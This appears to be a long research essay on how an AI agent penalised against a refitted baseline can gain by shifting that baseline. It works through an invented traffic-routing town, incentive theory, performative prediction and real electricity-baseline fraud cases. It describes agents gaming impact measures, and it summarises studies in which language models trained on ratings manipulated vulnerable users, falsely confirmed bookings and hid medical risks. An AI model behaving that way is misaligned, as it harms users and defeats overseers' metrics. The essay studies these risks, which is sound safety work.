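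An impact penalty doesn't remove the incentive to influence the thing it protects. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, represents a penalty on changes to a user's preferences as a twin graph, which has one copy of the world where the agent acts and a baseline copy where it does nothing or takes some safe action. The agent's action still affects its score through the user's preferences. The agent also gains by preventing the user from developing new interests, since those would be a departure from the baseline too. In a twin graph, the agent's actual choices have no effect on the baseline copy. Refitting the baseline to data the agent has influenced adds an arrow from the world where it acts to the baseline copy, so the agent can reduce the gap between them by changing either one.

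### Does the agent have to look ahead?

The last row of the table suggests a simple protection, which is to make the agent care only about the present week. This seems to work because this week's baseline depends on earlier traffic, which the agent can no longer change, and this week's traffic affects only later baselines, which it doesn't care about. This week's routes therefore can't affect this week's score through a baseline.

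But the test applies to a single decision, so someone has to choose what counts as one. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to an agent that acts repeatedly. One holds every other decision fixed, as the argument above does, and the other treats the agent's whole policy as one decision. The policy "always send the lorries" determined last week's traffic as well as this week's, so it affects this week's baseline, and therefore this week's penalty, through last week's traffic. The agent thus has an incentive to move the baseline when the decision is its whole policy, but not when the decision is a single week's choice. Which of the two matters depends on whether training adjusts each action by its immediate result or selects whole policies by how well they score.

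Treating the policy as a single decision has drawbacks, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show which weekly choice the incentive applies to, and it works only if there is one agent. Engineers who refit by a fixed rule can count as part of the environment, but if they change α when they suspect the agent of gaming the baseline, they are a second decision-maker and the simple test no longer applies.

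The baseline can also drift when the agent considers only the current week and has no incentive to move it. Suppose the engineers don't penalize the first 5 vehicles above the baseline, and each extra vehicle earns the agent 0.125 points a week (the 5 points divided by 40). The penalty for a sixth vehicle is more than it earns, so the agent always adds exactly five. It sends 105 vehicles an hour in week 1. The next baseline is 100.5, so it sends 105.5 in week 2. Traffic reaches 140 in week 71 and keeps rising for as long as extra vehicles earn anything. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition of an instrumental control incentive, so an engineer who checks only for those incentives would miss this drift.

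A temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect on the same short-sighted agent. Suppose the penalty has no tolerance band and the agent must send all 40 lorries down the residential road or none. At a baseline of 100, sending them brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of 40, so the agent sends none. If a bridge closure then forces the lorries onto that road for six weeks, the baseline rises to about 118.7. Keeping them there now brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of 21.3, a net loss of 16.3. Removing them brings a penalty of 18.7, because the road would be quieter than predicted. The agent therefore keeps them there after the bridge reopens, as it would at any baseline above 117.5. If it could send any number of lorries, it would match the baseline instead, and traffic would stay near 119.

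### Present, revealed and pursued

An agent that would gain from moving its baseline may never learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does behave that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Their example is a model that would score better by fitting its predictions to the test set, an incentive researchers hide by keeping the test set away from the model.

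The 100-week case in the town shows how an incentive could be present but hard to find. Suppose the agent learns by trying something new for a single week. It adds 40 lorries, incurs a penalty of 40, and then goes back to normal. The baseline has risen to 104, so normal traffic now counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs another 40 in total while the baseline returns to 100. The trial has brought a penalty of 80 and a reward of 5. Every such trial makes adding lorries look like a mistake, although adding them for 100 weeks would produce a net gain. A learner that tries out whole policies for two years at a time would find that gain.

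Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms reveal to a learner an incentive to change its own data. Their tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is the two-number prediction task from the previous section, where predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its squared error but removes all of the other number's variance in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because each update depends on the current round's error, and predicting zero is best for minimizing that error.

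The result changed with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations the learners often came to predict more than 0.5, even though the task and the error measure were the same as before.

The other test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and takes a full point from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the agent would value only the current round and so should defect. Agents almost always defected without population-based training but often cooperated when it was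 used, most of all when populations were large and copying was frequent.

Part of the explanation is that selection between learners works on a longer timescale than each learner's own updates. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round, so the longer timescale can't be the whole explanation.

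They attribute the rest to a correlation between an agent's successive moves. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so collects the reward for that earlier move now. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, again with a discount of zero but without a population. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It can then estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting. In three of the five runs the paper shows, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

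The paper's appendix reports that 10 of the 30 Q-learning runs failed the test, all from a prepared start. The researchers gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set the opening state to cooperation. Without this preparation, the agent always learned to defect. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. So the correlation can mislead a short-sighted learner, but in this test it did so only from a prepared start. In the town, the closed bridge would provide that kind of start.

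A lorry company could do the equivalent of population-based training as an ordinary business practice. Suppose it runs the agent in many similar towns and, every 26 weeks, copies the settings from the best-scoring towns to the worst. Krueger and colleagues scored each learner on the last step of the interval, so assume the company compares scores from week 26. In a town where the agent added 40 vehicles in week 1, the gap has fallen to 2.9 by then, and the agent's net score from the extra traffic is 2.1. In a town where it left the road alone, this part of the score is zero. The company therefore copies the settings that led to the extra traffic, even though over the full 26 weeks that traffic added 130 to the score and took away 374. This can happen even if each agent is completely short-sighted. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that setting an agent's discount factor to zero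 doesn't rule out this behaviour if people also choose between agents by their results.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised that user type's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, from matched starting conditions. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

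Some change in the audience was certain, because the researchers wrote it into the simulation. What they measured was the extra change from population-based training, and it appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. At low accuracy, population-based training went with less change than ordinary training. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If that holds more widely, a weak routing agent that leaves its baseline alone tells engineers little about a stronger one trained the same way. The pattern also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did. (Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment.)

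These results show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the objective stays the same. They are less informative about impact penalties, because none of the learners had one and, in the two small tests, a move was rewarded in the very next round. An agent that influences its own baseline would incur the largest penalties first and benefit over months, as the baseline is refitted. The learners in those tests also had only one or two numbers to adjust, so the experiments don't show whether a large model would be more or less likely to find a slow route to a higher score.

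### Evidence from language models

More recent work has used much more capable learners. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model held conversations, a second language model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the first model towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones. The method has no planned exploration, so it finds higher-scoring behaviour only when random variation in the model's replies produces it.

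Within a few rounds, the model learned to manipulate users for better ratings. When simulated users talked about wanting to take drugs again, it encouraged them. When a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, it claimed that the booking had gone through. Users rated such answers highly, so in these two settings the model only had to please or deceive the person rating it.

A third setting is closer to the lorry town. Undecided users asked whether they should do something harmful, such as skipping an essential medicine. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. It changed the user's situation first and got better ratings afterwards, just as the agent in the town would have to change the traffic before it could gain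 from a more favourable baseline.

The manipulation could also be selective. Williams and colleagues repeated the drug and self-control conversations with only 2% of users open to manipulation, and gave the model notes about each user's character. It learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. The model scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. A town-wide average could similarly hide a routing agent's effects if the agent moved the baseline on only a few roads, though nobody has shown an agent doing that.

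Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, if an engineer blocks one route to the baseline's data, the agent may learn to use another, since the town offers many.

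When Williams and colleagues gave the models a private space to reason in, some of the text was consistent with a plan to manipulate the user. More often, the models justified whatever training had rewarded. If a routing agent behaved like this, its written reasoning might not help engineers tell deliberate shaping from unintended absorption.

How much of this applies to a refitted baseline depends mostly on how long the manipulation takes to work. The language models got their better ratings within one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, which should favour slower strategies, and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the result so far doesn't support the idea that training finds strategies that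 take months to work. Each simulated user's rating rule also stayed the same throughout training. The model could change what a user did or believed, but those changes were never used to re-estimate the standard for a good answer, whereas refitting a baseline does re-estimate the standard from data the agent has influenced.

The users were also simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad answers. They argue that a small minority of real users would be enough to cause the problem, and they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes settings. Evidence for more drastic interference is thinner. Williams and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who used carefully designed sequences of training tasks to test whether models would progress from flattery to severe reward tampering, and found that they did so only in very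 rare cases. An agent can shape its baseline without access to the reward code, so we can't infer from those rare cases how often shaping would occur.

An agent might also try very hard to find out how its scorer works, but that wouldn't show that it would alter the data used to fit a baseline.

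## What do strategic classification and performative prediction add?

Two branches of machine learning theory study how people respond to the rules that score them and how those rules change in turn. Strategic classification deals with people who alter their features to get a better result from a classifier. Performative prediction deals with models whose deployment changes the data that engineers later use to judge or retrain them. Neither theory includes an impact penalty, so their results apply to the lorry town only by analogy.

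### A rule that people can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, but if a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books they didn't intend to read.

The paper turns this into a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects each person on the basis of their features x. The Contestant sees f and can change x to x′ at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a change is worth making if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the altered features to match the correct verdict h on the original ones, and its payoff is

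Pr[ f(x′) = h(x) ]

Because the Jury commits to its rule first, it can account for how people will respond. As an example with invented numbers, suppose children with more than 50 books at home deserve a school place, a place is worth 2 to their parents, and each extra book costs 0.04. Parents will buy at most 49 books to secure a place, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. The school therefore sets the bar at 100. A family with 51 books buys 49 more and gets in, while a family with 50 doesn't try. The school admits exactly the right children, but deserving families with fewer than 100 books have to buy more. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this kind of cost a social burden. They report that, within a broad class of assumptions about how people behave, assuming perfect rationality leads to the best rules with the largest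 burden.

A frozen baseline with live inputs fits this game well. The engineers' model predicts more cars on the residential road when the main road is slow, and the agent can cause a delay on the main road, much as a parent can buy books. Engineers who expected this could give the delay less weight, but to choose the right weight they would need to know what the agent gives up by causing a delay. Keeping the model secret wouldn't help for long. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out that people can often learn a classifier from its outputs, and every reward an agent receives in training reflects the model's output.

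The Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of reaching a state doesn't depend on the Contestant's path, as with the price of books. For general costs the problem is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the global optimum as computationally intractable. The town's weekly refitting doesn't meet the condition for efficiency, because under a squared penalty the agent incurs a smaller total penalty by reaching 140 vehicles gradually than in one jump.

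Refitting also changes the game. A parent who buys books doesn't change the school's rule. Even when the Jury has to learn its rule from examples, it sees people's original features, each paired with the correct verdict. With refitting, the agent in the town changes the examples, and nobody can pair a week after deployment with the correct answer, because that answer is the traffic the town would have had without the agent. Each family is also one of many and takes the rule as given, whereas a single agent's lorries can affect every count on the road.

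### Stable, optimal and correct

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the data depend on the model. Their distribution map takes a model m to D(m), the data that appear once someone deploys m. For instance, a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it. The performative risk of m is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(m) = average loss of m on D(m)

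An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model m has the lowest loss of any model on D(m), the data it produces, so refitting to that data gives m again.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. The chance of heads depends partly on a known feature of the coin and partly on the forecast. If each influence has a strength of 0.2 in their formulas, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads for one type of coin, which is correct. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the coins land heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its forecast has made the coins more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The recommender discussed earlier could likewise raise its accuracy by changing its users.

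The town's engineers want the correct estimate of traffic without the agent. Every D(m) describes a town with the agent in it, so they want neither model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about software that advises on decisions. Perdomo and colleagues leave out the case where nobody deploys the system, and a model that correctly predicts outcomes in that case doesn't minimise performative risk.

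### When repeated refitting settles

Under certain conditions on the loss, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, in earth mover's distance, when the model changes by one unit. That distance is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. γ is the least the loss curves around its minimum, and β is the most the loss's slope can change when the data change by one unit. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is not below 1, refitting may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the refitted forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

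For a baseline fitted to the average traffic count by squared error, γ equals β. If the engineers replace the baseline completely at each refit, the condition requires one extra vehicle in the baseline to lead the agent to add less than one vehicle to the road.

Suppose the agent considers only the current week. It adds u vehicles to the original 100, earns 40u − u²/2 from them (so each further vehicle is worth a little less), and pays a penalty of ½(100 + u − b)². Its best choice is

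u = 20 + (b − 100)/2

At a baseline of 100, the agent adds 20 vehicles. The engineers refit the baseline to 120, and the agent adds 30 instead of 20. They refit it to 130, and the agent adds 35. Here ε is one half, so the gap between traffic and the baseline halves with each refit, and both converge to 140. An agent with no penalty would also add 40 vehicles, so the penalty halves the extra traffic at first but eventually has no effect. The numbers are invented, but in this model a squared penalty loses its effect at any stable point, because the gap there is zero and a small change in traffic barely changes the penalty.

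Other responses to the baseline give different results:

- An agent that keeps traffic at 140 whatever the baseline has ε = 0. The theory is at its most reassuring here, since the first refit reaches the stable model, which is also the optimal one. The baseline is still wrong by 40 vehicles.
- An agent that always stays five vehicles above its baseline, inside a tolerance band, has ε = 1. No stable model exists, and the baseline keeps rising.
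- An agent that exactly matches its baseline, as a short-sighted one may when it pays for the absolute gap, also has ε = 1. Every level of traffic is then stable, including the original 100, until something like the closed bridge moves it.

So convergence doesn't show that the baseline is right. Once the baseline has settled at 140, new counts match the forecast and the engineers have no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods to minimise performative risk directly. In the town, even a perfect method of that kind could lead to a baseline of 140.

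The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why optimality is harder to check than stability. Engineers can test for stability by refitting a model to the data it produced. They can test for optimality only by comparing the model with every other model, each judged on the data it would produce. A test for correctness would require data from a town without the agent, which no choice of model can produce. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* finds one setting in which the no-deployment predictor survives retraining, but the estimate there also uses records from the world without the system.

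Kehrenberg and colleagues also stress that deploying a model can change the data without anyone manipulating it, as when drivers all follow the same advice. The same distinction separates absorption from deliberate shaping. The basic theory assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, but the town's drivers keep their habits. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Brown and colleagues extended the theory to data that depend on past deployments and again proved convergence to stable points.

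### Who moves first?

In the admissions game the school moves first, because parents read its rule before they act. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who moves first, or leads, depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past that filter, and the designer leads. If the designer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, this week's clicks depend mostly on how the filter reacts. Spammers then do best to choose emails based on how the filter will react to them, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who all log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and log back on.

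Their proof requires one side to move so much faster than the other that it reaches its best response before the slower side moves again. It also assumes that the agents learn to do about as well, on average, as they would with the best single fixed choice. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each move by the slower side. If engineers refit a baseline weekly, 200 updates would take nearly four years.

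It seems that quick refits make the routing agent the leader, while a baseline fixed in advance makes the engineers the leader. The claim about quick refits holds if the agent's policy changes slowly. Suppose the company retrains the agent once a year, judging each policy by 52 weeks of scores, while the engineers close a tenth of the gap each week. The baseline will have closed 99.6% of the gap by the end of the year. Adding 40 vehicles then raises a policy's score if they bring in more than about 7.7 a week, whereas against a frozen baseline they would have to bring in more than 40. So the company is choosing between policies partly by how the baseline reacts to them.

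But slower refitting doesn't necessarily put the engineers in the lead. An agent that adjusts its routes every hour moves faster than a weekly refit, so Zrnic and colleagues' result would make it the follower. They assume that such an agent responds to the current rule and ignores its effect on the next one. But an agent that adjusts hourly and plans 100 weeks ahead could accept the early penalties to move the baseline. Its total penalty for leading would be λΔ/α, which rises as each refit closes less of the gap but stays finite unless the baseline is frozen. Even with a frozen baseline, the engineers have committed only to a rule, and the agent can still alter live inputs such as the main-road delay.

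Zrnic and colleagues also find that both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In one example, agents can shift a feature by up to 2 units to raise a score that the designer predicts by linear regression. If the feature's true effect has size 1, the agents gain 0.5 when they lead and 0.4 when they follow. The designer's avoidable error is 0.25 when the agents lead and 0.4 when they follow. Agents that lead shift the feature by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the designer rely on it less.

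I doubt this helps the town. True outcomes stay fixed in that example, so a smaller error means a better model, but in the town the agent changes the outcome. When the baseline reaches 140, the engineers' forecasting error and the agent's penalty are both zero. The engineers and the agent are then doing as well as they can by their own measures, but the residents aren't players in the game. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet fully understand how the reversed order affects the people who interact with a model.

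### How much of the data must the agent control?

Research on algorithmic collective action asks how a group of users can steer a platform's model by coordinating the data they supply. Listeners might do this to promote lesser-known musicians, for example. Hardt and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, conclude that very small groups can have significant control. In the simplest version, every member adds the same unusual signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark, and attaches the label they want the model to learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the guarantee as

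success ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) · ξ

Success is the chance that the trained model gives the chosen label to a case that carries the signal. The group makes up a share p of the population, and ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data. The formula assumes that the platform learns the best possible classifier for the mixed data and that members can change labels as well as features. Weaker versions of the formula hold without these assumptions.

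If 1% of people take part and the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, the strategy works at least 90% of the time. If the signal occurs in 1% of ordinary data, that lower bound falls to 1%. For a pattern found in everyone's data (ξ = 1), the formula gives no guarantee until the group is more than half the population, though a smaller group might still succeed.

For the lorry town, this suggests that an agent's share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose the baseline model covers 200 roads and the agent uses one of them at night. Its lorries affect well under 1% of the records, but those include nearly every post-deployment record for that road at night. If the model estimates each road and hour separately, these records largely determine the baseline used to set the agent's penalty. If it uses one average for the whole town, the agent has much less influence,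 because raising 1% of the counts by 40 vehicles raises the average by only 0.4.

The theorem is about classifiers, which assign labels, whereas a baseline is a number. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) measures success in a way that is closer to the baseline case, by the distance between the model's parameters and the group's target. Other people's data can also work against a group, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) includes a term for this in its guarantee. But on the residential road, cars and lorries go into the same count, so ordinary drivers don't supply separate records that could outweigh the agent's.

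A single agent also avoids coordination problems, because one routing policy can direct every lorry. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that noise, especially in the labels, reduces a group's success. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) discuss how several groups may reinforce or obstruct one another. Two delivery companies on the same road would probably reinforce each other without any agreement, since each company's lorries would raise the baseline for both.

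Controlling the data is useful to the agent only if it can also change what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that its available actions could cause. In the town, the routing agent has this power even if the engineers never publish a forecast. The engineers could estimate a lower limit on it by measuring the effect of any one change in the agent's routes, but they would need a sound comparison with what would have happened without the change.

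### Changing a population while learning about it

The more an agent changes the town, the less we can learn from the records about what the town would be like without the agent. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for predictive models in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026). They study how well a model trained on a sample works for a wider population when the model's predictions change the sample, the population or both.

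One of their questions resembles the baseline problem. If a company retrains a model on people who have reacted to its predictions, how well would the model work for people who haven't? The people who reacted are like the town with the agent, and the others are like the town without it. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on the resulting error.

One case study uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017. A model predicts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and job centres offer those people training. If the training works, more of them find jobs, so the model has changed the outcomes it will later learn from. As job centres assign more people to training, the limit on how far the model's error in the population can differ from its error in the sample becomes looser. This weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that the actual error grows.

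In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues consider, the model's predictions hold in the sample but fail in the population. The refitted baseline could fail in much the same way: it could match every count on the road and still be 40 vehicles too high for the town without the agent. They also find, to their surprise, that retraining on altered samples can improve the guarantees. That result may not help the engineers, because the theory covers changes caused by predictions, and the agent's lorries alter the record even if no prediction influences them. The limits also depend on how many people in the sample changed their behaviour. A navigation app can record which of its users took another route, but the engineers can't tell from a road counter which cars would have been there anyway.

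*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) likewise separates changes that a deployed model causes from external ones, such as an ageing population. A refit to the total traffic count does not separate the two.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the admissions game, any change to the features counts as gaming, because the correct decision depends on the original features. Buying books, for example, doesn't make a child a better pupil. But people can also respond to a rule by improving what it is meant to measure, as a pupil does by studying for an entrance exam. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the same model of strategic behaviour can describe both gaming and improvement.

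An impact score needs a different test, because the lorries that raise the baseline are as real as any others. The agent has improved if traffic comes closer to what it would have been without the agent. It has gamed the score if traffic only comes closer to the baseline. Suppose the road would still carry 100 vehicles an hour without the agent, and the measured impact has fallen from 40 to 10. Any of these changes could explain the fall:

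| What the agent did | Traffic | Baseline | Measured impact | Distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 30 lorries off the road | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Kept its lorries there while the baseline rose | 140 | 130 | 10 | 40 |
| Added 20 more vehicles while the baseline rose further | 160 | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| Kept its 40 lorries and drove 30 regular cars away | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Training on the measured score would reward all four equally. Engineers might respond by penalizing the agent whenever the baseline rises, but they would then also penalize it for the school traffic, much as the cautious school made deserving families buy more books.

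A correct baseline would expose the two cases in which the baseline rose. It wouldn't distinguish taking lorries off the road from causing other people to stop using it, since both leave 110 vehicles an hour. To tell these apart, the engineers would have to measure who is on the road as well as how many vehicles there are.

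## What happened when people were paid against baselines estimated from their own behaviour?

The lorry town is invented, but electricity grid operators have paid real money against estimated baselines, and the customers they paid could influence the estimates. In these schemes, known as demand response, the operator asks customers to use less power when supplies are tight, for instance on a hot afternoon, and pays them for the reduction. No meter records the electricity that a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates it:

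payment = r · max(b − y, 0)

Here y is the customer's metered use during the event, b is the baseline and r is the payment per unit. The operator computes b from the customer's recent use, so a customer can earn more by using less during the event or by using more beforehand.

### The highest X of the last Y days

A common rule averages the X highest readings for the hour in question from the last Y days without an event. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) reports that the weekday rule is four of five at PJM (a US operator whose area includes Philadelphia), five of ten in New York and ten of ten in California.

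Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop under the four-of-five rule uses 100 kWh from 4 to 5 p.m. every day, at 12 cents per kWh, and the scheme pays 50 cents per kWh of reduction. In the week before a heatwave, the workshop runs idle machines on four afternoons, raising its use in that hour to 120 kWh each time. Its baseline rises to 120 kWh, because the rule drops the fifth, normal afternoon. During the event it uses its usual 100 kWh, and the operator pays it $10 for a 20 kWh reduction it didn't make. The extra electricity cost $9.60, so the workshop gains almost nothing from one event. But event days don't count towards later baselines, so a second event the next day brings another $10 at no further cost.

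Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, give a formula for this incentive when the baseline is a plain average of the last N ordinary days and customers pay a penalty for exceeding it during an event. Using one extra kWh today earns the customer M · r/N, where M is the expected number of future events whose baselines will include today's reading.

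Suppose every day has the same chance p of an event and the season is long. Today's reading stays in the average until N more ordinary days have passed, and about N · p/(1 − p) events will occur in that time, which gives us M. The gain per extra kWh is therefore r · p/(1 − p). This doesn't depend on N, because a longer window gives each reading less weight but keeps it for proportionally longer. Wang and Tang's simulations are consistent with this result. When every day in the window counted, customers inflated their baselines by almost the same amount whether the window was three days or seven.

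### What the models predict

Wang and Tang model a customer who chooses each day's use to maximise its total payoff over a season, without knowing when events will come. They prove that such a customer never uses less than it otherwise would on ordinary days, and never more on event days. It cuts its use during an event only if its baseline is above a certain threshold. Below that, the payment doesn't make up for the inconvenience, so an operator that sets baselines too low loses real reductions.

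They then simulated the customer with one apartment's morning electricity use over 93 weekdays, adding random noise to create more data. Higher payments led to more inflation. With a seven-day window, inflation was lowest when the rule counted six or seven of the days. It almost disappeared when the rule counted all seven and the payment was half the retail price.

Ellman and Xiao (2021) estimated the cost of the manipulation using a model based on a New York scheme that pays $3 per kWh, with about three events expected in a 150-day season. In the model, the customer made the same true reduction during events whether or not it could manipulate its baseline. When it could, its net benefit was 63% higher, and the utility paid 50% more per unit of true reduction.

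Under the formula, with p = 0.02, an extra kWh on an ordinary day earns the customer about 6 cents. The customer can add one kWh by charging a battery, which costs 2 cents, but a second would mean running more appliances, at 20 cents, so it adds only the first. When Ellman and Xiao gave two consecutive days a 50% chance of an event, the customer also ran the appliances in the days before, and the utility's cost per unit of true reduction was 70% higher than without manipulation. Even with temperature forecast errors of 5 degrees, the customer got 90% of the best achievable result.

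An automatic controller can do all this for a customer. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulated a year in a Honolulu household with solar panels and a 27 kWh battery. The scheme paid for each month's average reduction between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. The controller planned 35 days ahead to minimise the household's net costs.

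| Monthly payment per kW | Average baseline | Average load during events | Share of the apparent reduction due to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.1 kW | 0.1 kW | – |
| $2 | 1.1 kW | −0.4 kW | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 kW | −1.7 kW | 73% |

A negative load means that the household sent power to the grid. The share at the lower payment ranged from 3% in January to 94% in October. The controller inflated the baseline because that lowered the household's costs, though nobody had told it to. Ellman and Xiao warn that customers with such controllers may manipulate their baselines without knowing it.

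The 66% depends on an assumption about how the household would have used its battery without the scheme. Many battery schedules would have given it the same bill. Ellman and Xiao compared the results with a schedule in which the battery covers most of the evening demand. If the household would have drawn more from the grid in the evenings, less of the rise would count as inflation.

### A paper mill in Maine

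The clearest field evidence comes from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices wholesale electricity markets. In July 2007 a mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, joined a scheme run by New England's grid operator. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains how the scheme set baselines. A customer's first baseline was its average use over five business days. The operator then updated the baseline by taking a weighted average of the old one and each new day's reading, which is the smoothing rule from the lorry town. It left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut its use.

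The mill normally ran a generator that supplied part of its electricity. On each of the five baseline days, it cut the generator's output by 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and raised it again just after measurement ended at 6 p.m. During those hours it drew about 19 MW from the grid instead of about 16 MW, and the replacement power cost it about $10,000.

The mill then offered to reduce its use on almost every working day, nearly always at the lowest price the rules allowed. The operator accepted almost all of these offers, so most days never entered the average. By the following February, the baseline had fallen only from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW. According to FERC, the mill did not run its generator more than usual or use less electricity during that time. The operator paid $5,015 for the first day and $445,901 in total. The mill received 85% of this, and the company that had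 enrolled it kept the rest.

FERC ordered the mill to pay a $5 million penalty and give up the $379,016 it had received. The mill denied that it had intentionally created a misleading baseline. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records a pretrial settlement in which the mill accepted the facts about its generator and its offers but neither admitted nor denied fraud. By then the mill was bankrupt and unlikely to pay in full.

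FERC pursued others over the same scheme. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation* reports that Rumford Paper Company, another Maine mill, agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up $2.8 million in profits, also without admitting or denying the allegations. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) reports that FERC also assessed penalties of $7.5 million against a consultancy and $1.25 million against its managing member.

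### Was it common?

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how many customers manipulate their baselines, because investigators look where they already suspect manipulation. *Money for Nothing* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) looked for it among all 71 participants that PJM called on in the Philadelphia area between January 2010 and August 2011.

They were particularly interested in a method that requires no change in electricity use. In their example, a shipyard makes steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, using 100 MWh an hour, and assembles ships for the rest of the week, using 60 MWh an hour. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes entirely from Mondays and Tuesdays, and it is paid for saving 40 MWh an hour that it would not have used anyway. The engineers made the same kind of selection when they fitted the baseline only to hours without lorries, which made the lorries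 invisible.

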